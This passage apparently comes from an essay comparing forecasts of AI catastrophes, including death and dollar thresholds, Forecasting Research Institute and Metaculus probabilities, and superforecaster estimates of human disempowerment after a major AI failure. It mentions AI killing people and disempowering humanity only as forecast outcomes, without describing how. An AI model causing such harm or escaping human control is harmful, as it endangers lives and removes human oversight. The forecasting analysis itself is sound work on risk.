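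Even the dollar figures are misleading. Fifty deaths are enough for the Forecasting Research Institute's event, so it could happen with damage far below the $100 billion threshold. Any forecaster who expects an AI-related accident to kill 50 people will give the event a high probability, however much financial damage they expect. In the MIT study, the dollar threshold is the easier one to meet.

The forecasts also differ too much to combine. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an event by 2050 and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it happened, which implies roughly 16% by 2031. Metaculus forecasters gave 80% for an event with twice as many deaths by about the same date, counting only malfunctions. The money threshold on Metaculus is a hundredth of the institute's, which may explain part of the gap. But the harder Metaculus question is stricter on both deaths and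 money, and its median is still 40%.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about how people would respond to a disaster, which few forecasters have estimated. On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 69%. This is much higher than the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment after a trillion-dollar failure, but both estimates could be right, since a government can respond badly to a disaster and still keep control of the country.
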